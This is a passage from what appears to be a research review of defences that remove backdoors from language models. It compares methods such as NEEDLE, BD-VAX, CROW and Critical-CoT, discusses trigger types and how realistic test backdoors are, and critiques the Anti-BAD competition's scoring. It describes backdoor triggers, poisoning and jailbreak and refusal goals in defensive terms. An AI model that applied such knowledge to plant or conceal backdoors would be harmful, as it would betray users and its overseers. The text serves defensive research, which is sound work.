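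Removal results on models with 27 billion parameters or more are mixed. Iwahana and colleagues report that their dummy backdoor works on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that a jailbreak backdoor designed to persist survived every defence they tested at the paper's main settings. These included further safety training, the only defence they tried on models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Neither result shows how the usual defences would rank at that scale.

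Methods that search the weights for traces of a backdoor may have particular trouble with large models. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models, because the traces become statistically insignificant in large ones. Their finding is about detection, but BD-VAX also looks for suspicious weights before repairing them, so it would be worth testing at 27 billion parameters or more.

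Researchers would not have to train all the models for such a test themselves. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each configuration, they also trained a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples, which is the kind of control that Xu and colleagues recommend. They tested whether a defender can find the trigger, but a removal test could use the same models and controls.

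### Backdoors in the model's reasoning

A backdoor can be removed if the attacker trains the false reasoning step into the weights instead of putting it in the prompt. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) tested a defence against both kinds of attack on models with 13 to 20 billion parameters. The defence fine-tunes the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate answers written by a clean second model, which points out a suspicious phrase or reasoning step, ignores it and solves the problem normally. In the second, it trains on pairs of good and bad answers, some of which teach it not to raise false alarms.

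Two success rates are necessary here. The reasoning ASR is the share of responses that contain the attacker's false step, and the target ASR is the share that end with the attacker's answer. For the trained backdoors, Truong and Le report these rates:

| Model | Reasoning ASR before (%) | Target ASR before (%) | Reasoning ASR after (%) | Target ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.91 | 70.12 | 0.20–0.65 | 0.00–0.12 |
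| Qwen3-14B | 98.94 | 85.23 | 0.10–0.59 | 0.00–0.22 |
| Llama-2-13B | 83.84 | 15.12 | 0.32–0.65 | 0.00–0.20 |

The ranges cover three reasoning datasets. On Llama 2, the backdoor corrupts the reasoning on more than 80% of triggered prompts, but its target ASR alone would be too low to include it in a comparison. The minimum starting ASR should therefore apply to the reasoning rate.

A model can score low on both measures and still be less accurate than it was before the attack. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS solved 93.9% of problems before the attack. After the repair, it solved 72.4% of triggered problems, close to the 74.4% that the backdoored model solved without the trigger, so Truong and Le attribute the remaining errors to the attack. The attacker's training lowered accuracy by roughly 20 points, and removing the backdoor didn't restore it.

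It is unclear how well the defence works against triggers it has not seen. Truong and Le write that they tested it on two new triggers, "@_@" and "In arcane parlance", but they also give both as examples of triggers in the defensive training data. If the defended models had already learned to ignore these two, the results would overstate how well the defence works on new triggers. Repeating the test with triggers that were not in the training data would resolve this.

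The comparison with other defences is also less informative than it looks. On GSM8K, Critical-CoT left a reasoning ASR of 0.40%, compared with 90.1% for clean fine-tuning and 2.2% for a method that shuffles the reasoning steps and their words. The shuffling method also cut accuracy on clean problems to 31.6%. These figures appear to come from the attack through the prompt, which leaves clean fine-tuning nothing to remove. Clean fine-tuning might do better against a backdoor in the weights.

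### Which triggers and goals the tests cover

Most tests use a fixed string to trigger a fixed kind of response. The next table shows what else the comparisons discussed so far cover. "None" means none in these comparisons.

| Trigger or way of implanting it | Attack goals | Defences tested | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word or phrase | Refusal, insults, code, jailbreaking | Nearly all | Results vary with goal and model |
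| Phrase giving the year | Refusal, insults, code, jailbreaking | Fine-tuning, OSFT, CROW, CleanGen, pruning, BEEAR, BD-VAX, NEEDLE | The model need not understand dates |
| Parts spread through the prompt | Refusal, jailbreaking, biased opinions | Six in *BackdoorLLM*, dummy backdoor | Often weak before the defence |
| Writing style or sentence structure | Jailbreaking, insults | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, CROW, BEEAR, dummy backdoor | Only the dummy backdoor tested on insults |
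| Topic | Biased opinions | CROW, CleanGen | Llama 2 only |
| False reasoning step | Wrong answers | Critical-CoT, clean fine-tuning and four others | Word and phrase triggers only |
| Poisoned human feedback | Jailbreaking | Safety training, CROW, BEEAR, pruning | Starting ASR of 26.9% |
| Several turns of conversation | None | None | No removal result |

The year triggers are weak evidence about backdoors that react to a date, because a model can learn the phrase simply as a string. Hughes and colleagues designed a slightly harder version, in which ordinary prompts contain "the year is 2026" and poisoned ones contain "the year is 2027". The model then has to use the number but can still ignore its meaning. A stronger test would replace the phrase with mentions of events that reveal the date.

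*ToxScreen* handles topics more carefully. For one group of backdoors, the training prompts refer to Joe Biden only by other names, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the test uses "Joe Biden". If the backdoor fires, the model must have learned something more general than the strings in its training prompts. In another group, the model responds negatively to a famous person whenever the conversation concerns them, with no inserted trigger. These backdoors would suit a removal test well because NEEDLE and OSFT need a definite trigger, and it is not obvious what trigger a defender would give them.

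The dummy backdoor method worked well against distributed triggers, but under easy conditions. Iwahana and colleagues put "2024" and a random string in separate places in the prompt. Removing the dummy backdoor lowered the ASR from 65.66% to 0% on Llama, from 49.49% to 1.01% on Qwen and from 32.32% to 0% on Mistral. The conditions were easy because all three backdoors started with an ASR below 80%, and because the defender added the dummy examples during the training that implanted the unknown backdoor instead of repairing a finished model.

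In the same setting, one dummy backdoor disabled three others at once. Their triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence structure, and each backdoor had an ASR of 4.04% or less afterwards on all three models. This is encouraging for a defender who doesn't know how many backdoors a model has, provided the backdoors all have the same attack goal.

Multi-turn conversations are a larger gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their defence tests mostly use a single prompt and a single answer, whereas real jailbreaks often take several turns. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (October 2026) describes backdoors for longer conversations in which the trigger appears in the model's own answer, so a filter that checks only the user's messages would miss it. Reese and colleagues also believe that current detection methods cannot handle abstract concepts and conversational context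 as triggers.

### Are these backdoors realistic?

Even if the triggers were more varied, most backdoors used for testing would come from brief, cheap fine-tuning. In their LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that such backdoors are unrealistic. A backdoor is worth defending against only if the model passes ordinary checks of its capabilities and behaviour, since otherwise nobody would deploy it. After training a few hundred backdoored models, they concluded that simple methods of inserting a backdoor often damage the model too much for it to pass these checks.

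The backdoored models scored about the same as controls fine-tuned on clean data on three benchmarks of common sense and school science. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, their scores differed from the controls' by −7.5 to +10 points.

When Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of random words as triggers, many besides the planted one worked. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. A defence could therefore reach an ASR of 0% by disabling the planted trigger, while hundreds of other words still made the model answer harmful requests.

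They also object that a fixed phrase leading to a fixed behaviour is too simple a threat model, because language models are quickly becoming more aware of their own situation. An attacker might not need a secret phrase if the model could recognise, for example, that it was working for a particular company.

Hughes and colleagues nevertheless defend using simple backdoors as a baseline, because a defence that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. Simple backdoors are also practical, because experimenters know the trigger, and so can measure the ASR, and because it is feasible to train hundreds of models with matching controls. *ToxScreen* also gives a more favourable account of the group's backdoors, which worked on types of harmful request not seen in training and caused almost no loss of performance on most clean tasks.

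Using a crude backdoor as a baseline is reasonable, but a defence's failure on it is more informative than a success, because removing a crude backdoor does not show that the defence could remove a careful one. Even a failure can mislead if the model is badly damaged. A method aimed at one trigger might fail on a model with hundreds of accidental triggers and still work on a cleaner backdoor.

Experimenters could reduce this problem by auditing the backdoored models as well as requiring a minimum ASR. In *BackdoorLLM*, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with jailbreak backdoors comply with 27 to 38% of harmful requests that lack the trigger, compared with about 21% for the original model. An ordinary safety check might detect the difference. The 13-billion-parameter models comply with 9 to 12% of these requests, about the same as their original, and all five of their jailbreak backdoors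 pass the minimum ASR. The 13-billion models would have been a better choice for testing defences than the 7-billion models that Li and colleagues used.

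## What the defender may know, and the Anti-BAD competition

A comparison is unfair if the defences start with different information, even when the backdoors are carefully built. In the NEEDLE comparison, Kim and colleagues gave two of the five methods the trigger. In *BackdoorLLM*, CleanGen could use a second model, while quantization had only the suspicious weights. Someone who downloads a model from a public site will usually have the weights and perhaps some data of their own, but won't know whether there is a trigger or what it is.

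### What each defence needs

The table covers the main defences discussed so far, plus weight averaging, the baseline in the Anti-BAD competition. "Another model" means one the defender has to get from elsewhere.

| Defence | Trigger | Attack goal | Clean data | Harmful prompts | Another model | Extra computation when generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | No | No | No | No | No | No |
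| Temperature search | To choose the setting | To choose the setting | No | For jailbreaking, to choose the setting | No | No |
| Pruning (Wanda) | No | No | Plain text | No | No | No |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| CROW | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| BD-VAX | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| BEEAR | No | In general terms | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dummy backdoor | No | Yes | Yes | For jailbreaking | No | No |
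| OSFT | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| NEEDLE | Yes | Follows from the trigger | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CleanGen | No | No | No | No | One without the backdoor | Yes |
| GPT-Judge | No | No | No | No | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Weight averaging | No | No | No | No | At least one, which may have its own backdoor | No |

For NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger and where it goes in the prompt, but has neither the original model nor the attacker's training data. Because the defender knows the trigger, they can add it to prompts on any subject and learn the attack goal from the model's responses. They can also measure the ASR after each change to the settings. To protect the model's refusals, NEEDLE needs harmful requests with both refusals and compliant answers, so the defender must find or generate some harmful text.

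The dummy backdoor method requires the defender to know less but to have more harmful text. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attack goal but not the trigger. Against jailbreak backdoors, they first train the model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, then to refuse 200 such requests. Between the two stages, the model has two working jailbreak backdoors, and some organisations would be unwilling to create such a model even briefly.

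Some defenders control training, which is another advantage the table leaves out. Iwahana and colleagues also test a defender who trains the model on outside data and can mix the dummy examples into that data from the start. A user who receives a finished model cannot do this, so results from the training setting belong in a separate comparison.

### One ranking for unequal defenders

Averaged over Gemma and Qwen, NEEDLE leaves an ASR of 3.3%, OSFT 29.5%, BD-VAX 32.7%, CROW 34.1% and clean fine-tuning 67.3%. However, a defender can only run NEEDLE or OSFT if they have the trigger. Without it, the best two methods are BD-VAX and CROW, which have almost the same ASR. CROW did much more damage to Gemma's capabilities, so BD-VAX would be the better choice of the two.

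Kim and colleagues intend NEEDLE to follow a separate method that finds the trigger. The fair comparison is therefore between a trigger search plus NEEDLE and a method that needs no search. If the search finds the trigger in a share q of backdoored models, and the defender leaves the others alone, then

expected ASR = q · (ASR after removal) + (1 − q) · (ASR before removal).

The backdoors in this comparison started at about 99%, and NEEDLE reduced them to 3.3%, so the search has to succeed on about 70% of models before the combination beats BD-VAX on average. If the defender could tell when the search had failed, they could use BD-VAX in those cases, and NEEDLE would only help. Failure may be hard to recognize, however, because Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoored model may respond to many words besides the planted one, so a search could return a working trigger that is not the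 attacker's.

CleanGen needs a different check, because it is useful mainly when the suspicious model can do something that the reference model can't, for example because somebody has fine-tuned it on medical records. Otherwise, the defender could just use the reference model. A good test would use such a pair, measure whether the special ability survives, and include the reference model alone in the results table. If the reference model alone has a low ASR and does equally well on ordinary prompts, CleanGen adds computation without improving the results.

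A company that has found a trigger by accident, or that has an older version of its own model, has extra information and should use it, so needing such information doesn't make NEEDLE or CleanGen a bad method. The comparison needs to state who could run each defence, and rank each one only against others that the same defender could run.

### Choosing a temperature with the answers in hand

Experimenters can also pass information about the attack to a defence through its settings. Li and colleagues list the temperature search as a defence that needs no data. Running a model at a given temperature needs none, but they chose the temperature by searching from 0 to 3, and found that 0.5 was most effective against jailbreaking and 3.0 preferable against refusal. That search requires running triggered prompts at each temperature and counting how often the model gives the response the attacker wanted.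 A defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do this, and would not know which of the two values to use.

The values are far apart because temperature affects the two scores in opposite ways. Suppose the backdoored model gives each token of the attacker's apology a 99% probability and spreads the other 1% evenly over 1,000 tokens, and the software samples only from the 50 most probable tokens. At a temperature of 3, the intended token's probability falls to about 49%, and the chance of getting three in a row is about 11%. Most responses will no longer contain "I am sorry", so the measured ASR falls sharply.

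Ordinary answers degrade more, because the model is usually less certain of each word. The probability of the token from the earlier example falls from 90% to 30%, and the model would write ten such tokens in a row less than once in 100,000 attempts. Real text might degrade less than this, because some of the alternative tokens would also make sense. Still, a setting that disrupts a memorised apology is very likely to disrupt a recipe or a piece of code.

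The ASR of 18.05% that Li and colleagues report at this temperature may therefore come from a model that mostly writes nonsense, and their perplexity figures could not show this.

For a jailbreak backdoor, nonsense counts as a success for the attacker, so a search that minimises the jailbreak ASR will tend to avoid high temperatures, as this one did. But a temperature of 0.5 makes the model's most likely tokens even more likely. The probability of the apology tokens in the example would rise from 99% to almost 100%, so this setting would barely affect a refusal backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the attack goal would have to choose between ruining the model's answers and doing very little.

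Searching on the test prompts also produces small improvements by chance. Suppose Li and colleagues tried seven temperatures and none of them affected an average jailbreak ASR of 84%. If the 495 responses for the five backdoors (99 each) were independent, each average would have a standard error of about 1.65 points. The lowest of seven such averages would typically be 1.35 standard errors, or 2.2 points, below the true value. The effect would be smaller in practice because every temperature is tested on the same prompts. But the search lowered jailbreak ASR by only 0.67 points, which could easily be the result of picking the best of several equivalent settings.

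CROW's coefficient for refusal gave it an advantage in *BackdoorLLM* similar to the one from temperature. Any defence with a strength setting can gain such an advantage if its developers adjust the setting after seeing the test results.

### A test with held-out attacks

The remedy is to choose each setting on one group of backdoors and measure the result on another. Let D be the development backdoors and E the test backdoors. For each defence, the experimenters choose the setting

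s* = the s that minimises the mean ASR over D, subject to U₀ − U(s) ≤ ε,

where ε is again the limit on lost utility. They then fix s* and report the ASR for every backdoor in E. They shouldn't run the test again with a different setting if the result disappoints them.

The backdoors in D and E should have different trigger strings, and if the developers claim that their method works without knowing the attack goal, different goals too. Dividing *BackdoorLLM* by attack name would not ensure this, because its attacks share trigger strings. If BadNets were in D and CTBA in E, D would already contain part of the test trigger. To test the temperature search on a different goal, experimenters would choose 3.0 on refusal backdoors and use it against jailbreaking, or choose 0.5 on jailbreaking backdoors and use it against refusal. Li and colleagues publish neither result.

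E should also include at least one model family that is not in D. CROW's published settings came from older models, and its refusal results were much worse on Qwen than on Llama 2. Each developer should get the same number of attempts on D, or the same computing time, because a method with fifty trials has more chances to find a good setting than one with a single recommended value.

A defender without the trigger can follow the same procedure by training their own backdoors into copies of a similar model, choosing the settings on those copies, and then applying the defence once to the suspicious model. The hard part is making their own backdoors similar enough to the unknown one.

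Competitions can enforce the separation better than authors can, because the organisers keep the answers. In the trigger synthesis track of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), participants tried to reconstruct the triggers of compromised networks, and the organisers scored their guesses against the secret true triggers. A public leaderboard gave feedback from July to October, with up to five submissions a day, but a separate test phase determined the final ranking. Anti-BAD later applied much the same arrangement to stopping backdoors.

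### How Anti-BAD worked

The Anti-BAD Challenge (Anti-Backdoor Challenge for Post-Trained Large Language Models) was an official competition of IEEE SaTML 2026, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning held in Munich in March 2026. It had three tracks with two tasks each:

- In the generation track, the models follow instructions in English and write free text.
- In the classification track, they assign labels to English texts.
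- In the multilingual track, they assign labels to texts in more than 35 languages.

For each task, participants received three backdoored models with the same architecture, from families such as Llama and Qwen. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Call for Participation*, the organisers poisoned each model with a different, undisclosed method. Participants did not get the training data, the triggers or a clean version of the model.

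The development phase ran from 7 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. In *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, the Anti-BAD Challenge's organisers promised teams a scoring program and validation sets with clean and poisoned inputs for practice. Teams could therefore study working triggers then. In the test phase, they received new models and new inputs without the correct answers. Only teams that had taken part in the development phase could enter the test phase. The organisers extended it by two days, to 9 February, because of technical problems with the platform.

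Teams submitted the defended models' answers, not the models. Those who also submitted code had to show that it could reproduce the answers within 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, a limit that discourages retraining that takes a lot of computation. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* say that the organisers expected test-phase solutions to concentrate on the models' parameters. But scoring only the answers also rewards a team that filters suspicious words out of the input and leaves the backdoor in the weights. A high score therefore shows that the backdoor did not fire on the test inputs, though it may still be in the model.

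The conditions were strict in most respects, but participants had two things that an ordinary defender lacks. They had three models for the same task, each with a different backdoor, and the whole batch of test inputs, including the poisoned ones. A string that occurs unusually often in such a batch is a good candidate for the trigger, whereas the user of a downloaded model may not see the trigger until the attack happens.

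Having three models makes weight averaging possible, and the organisers supplied it as the baseline in the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit*. They credit the method to a 2024 paper by Arora, He and colleagues. In a simplified picture, the weights of model k are

θ_k = θ₀ + c + b_k,

where θ₀ is the original model, c the change from learning the ordinary task and b_k the change from learning the backdoor. With equal weighting, the average of three models is

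θ₀ + c + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)/3.

The average keeps the change that all three models share and reduces each separate backdoor to a third of its size, which may make it too weak to work. This method requires the backdoors to differ enough from each other. Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers with the same goal shift a model's activations in similar directions. If the backdoors also changed the weights in similar ways, they would partly survive the averaging.

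### Two scoring formulas

The organisers published two different formulas. In the description of the tasks, the overall score is clean task utility minus ASR:

score = U − ASR.

The final leaderboard of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) instead uses the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation:

score = √(U · M).

The leaderboard does not define mitigation M. The calculations below assume the natural reading, M = 1 − ASR. A defended model with a utility of 0.95 and a mitigation of 0.60 scores √(0.95 × 0.60) = 0.755, or 75.5%. If a team submitted the answers of an undefended model whose backdoor always works, M would be 0 and so would the score, however well the model did on clean inputs.

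The choice of formula can change which defence wins. Compare the defence in the example with one that has a utility of 0.70 and a mitigation of 0.82:

| Utility | Mitigation | ASR | Geometric mean | Utility minus ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 75.5% | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 75.8% | 0.52 |

The geometric mean favours the more balanced defence, and the difference favours the other. Neither formula measures what a particular user needs. A model with a utility of 0.60 and a mitigation of 0.95 also scores 75.5%, but a hospital and a game company might disagree about which of the two models is better.

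### The February 2026 results

The organisers announced the results on 18 February 2026. Nine teams appear on the test leaderboard. The table gives percentage scores for the top three teams, two other teams and the organisers' two reference entries. For each task, the clean reference is a model trained on data without a backdoor.

| Task | AIST_ICT (1st) | UNIST (2nd) | ptrcklv (3rd) | trkosire (5th) | nidala (7th) | Clean reference | Weight averaging |
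|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 91.29 | 89.69 | 90.59 | 91.20 | 87.29 | 91.20 |
| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 92.79 | 93.64 | 93.42 | 93.08 | 89.44 | 92.87 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 87.26 | 83.90 | 77.92 | 76.34 | 88.15 | 75.73 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 87.64 | 91.69 | 75.02 | 75.20 | 91.86 | 75.20 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 95.11 | 94.30 | 93.75 | 89.81 | 96.82 | 89.47 |
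| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 68.33 | 67.32 | 71.29 | 60.40 | 71.14 | 62.44 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 87.07 | 86.76 | 83.67 | 81.00 | 87.45 | 81.15 |

AIST_ICT won, finishing almost four points ahead of UNIST and nearly ten ahead of the weight-averaging baseline. Its lead over the baseline comes entirely from the classification tasks, where it scores about 20 points higher on each. On both generation tasks, weight averaging scores slightly higher than AIST_ICT.

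The generation track is the most relevant to repairing a chat model, and the methods score almost the same on it. The best seven teams average between 91.3 and 92.1% over the two tasks, and weight averaging is near the top of that range at 92.0%. The team with the best generation average, nidala, finished seventh overall. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, and differences this small may well be due to chance.

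The clean reference scores only 71.14% on the second multilingual task, so the winner's 76.21% need not mean that the defence failed to stop the backdoor. Either the task is hard, or a clean model often gives the attacker's label by mistake. AIST_ICT scored higher than the clean reference on five of the six tasks. This does not show that it removed backdoors more completely, because combining several models can raise accuracy, and a defence that steers a classifier away from the attacker's label may choose it less often than a clean model would.

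The winner beat weight averaging by 6.9 points in average classification score on the development models and by 20.2 points on the separate test models. The test tasks were not much harder, since the clean reference lost only three points between the phases. Weight averaging lost almost 14 points, so the development results had made it look much more dependable on classification than it was.

### The second-placed method

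UNIST, a South Korean university, outlines its team's method. For the generation tasks, the team quantized the models, hoping the small rounding errors would disturb the backdoors, and then merged the models, keeping only what they had in common. For the tasks with labels, the team looked for abnormal changes in the parameters and reduced their influence, filtered suspicious tokens from the input, and corrected the models' overconfidence in wrong answers.

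On generation, UNIST's scores differ from those of plain weight averaging by +0.09 and −0.08 points, so the extra steps gained practically nothing. The team's other techniques raised the score on each of the two classification tasks by about 12 points, but the outline does not give each technique's contribution.

UNIST also writes that the team found the abnormal parameters by comparing clean models with backdoored ones, which is surprising because the competition supplied no clean checkpoints. The team may have used the public Llama or Qwen models from which the organisers started, or trained its own clean models. If so, the condition that there is no clean reference was less strict in practice than it sounds, because anyone who recognises the model family can download the original. A real defender can often do the same, so this is not a flaw in the method, but the table of what each defence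 needs should list the need for clean models. UNIST states that the method uses no prior knowledge of the attack patterns.

AIST_ICT and ptrcklv do not appear to have published their methods. The rules required the top three teams to submit their code and a detailed report, but the organisers promised to keep the code private and use it only for verification. Other researchers therefore cannot yet run the winning defence on the backdoors in *BackdoorLLM* or the NEEDLE comparison.

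### What the overall score hides

The leaderboard doesn't report utility and mitigation separately, but a score S limits both. Since utility cannot exceed 1, mitigation must be at least S². AIST_ICT's 90.86% on the first generation task therefore implies a mitigation of at least 82.6% and an ASR of at most 17.4%. Its 76.21% on the second multilingual task allows any ASR from 0 to 41.9%. That score could come from a model whose backdoor never works but which gets some clean inputs wrong, or from one that answers every clean input correctly but whose backdoor still works on about two in five triggered inputs.

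The overall score is the plain average of the six tasks, so the four tasks with labels make up two thirds of it. Averaging also makes a team that failed badly on one task look mediocre on all of them. For example, the team DCL placed eighth with 63.64%, but it scored 91.21% and 89.11% on the generation tasks and 22.54% on the first multilingual task.

The organisers originally planned to rank the teams within each track and combine the ranks. If the published task scores are averaged within each track and ranked this way, AIST_ICT still wins, but narrowly, with a rank total of 8 against 9 for UNIST (lower is better). Team trkosire is third with 10, ahead of ptrcklv with 12. AIST_ICT's large margin on classification matters much less under this method because it earns only a single first place, and its sixth place on generation adds 6 to its total.

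The scores may also include a little of the selection that the competition was designed to prevent. If the platform showed scores during the week-long test phase, a team could have tried several settings and kept the best. The starter kit allows 14 submissions in total for this phase, while the rules allow five per track. With so few attempts the gain would probably be small, but the differences between teams on generation are also small.

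The published scores don't report results separately for the three backdoors in a task, so readers may not be able to tell if a defence stopped two of them but missed the third. The scores also omit measures that mattered in the NEEDLE comparison, such as how often the model answers harmful requests and how much its ordinary predictions have changed.
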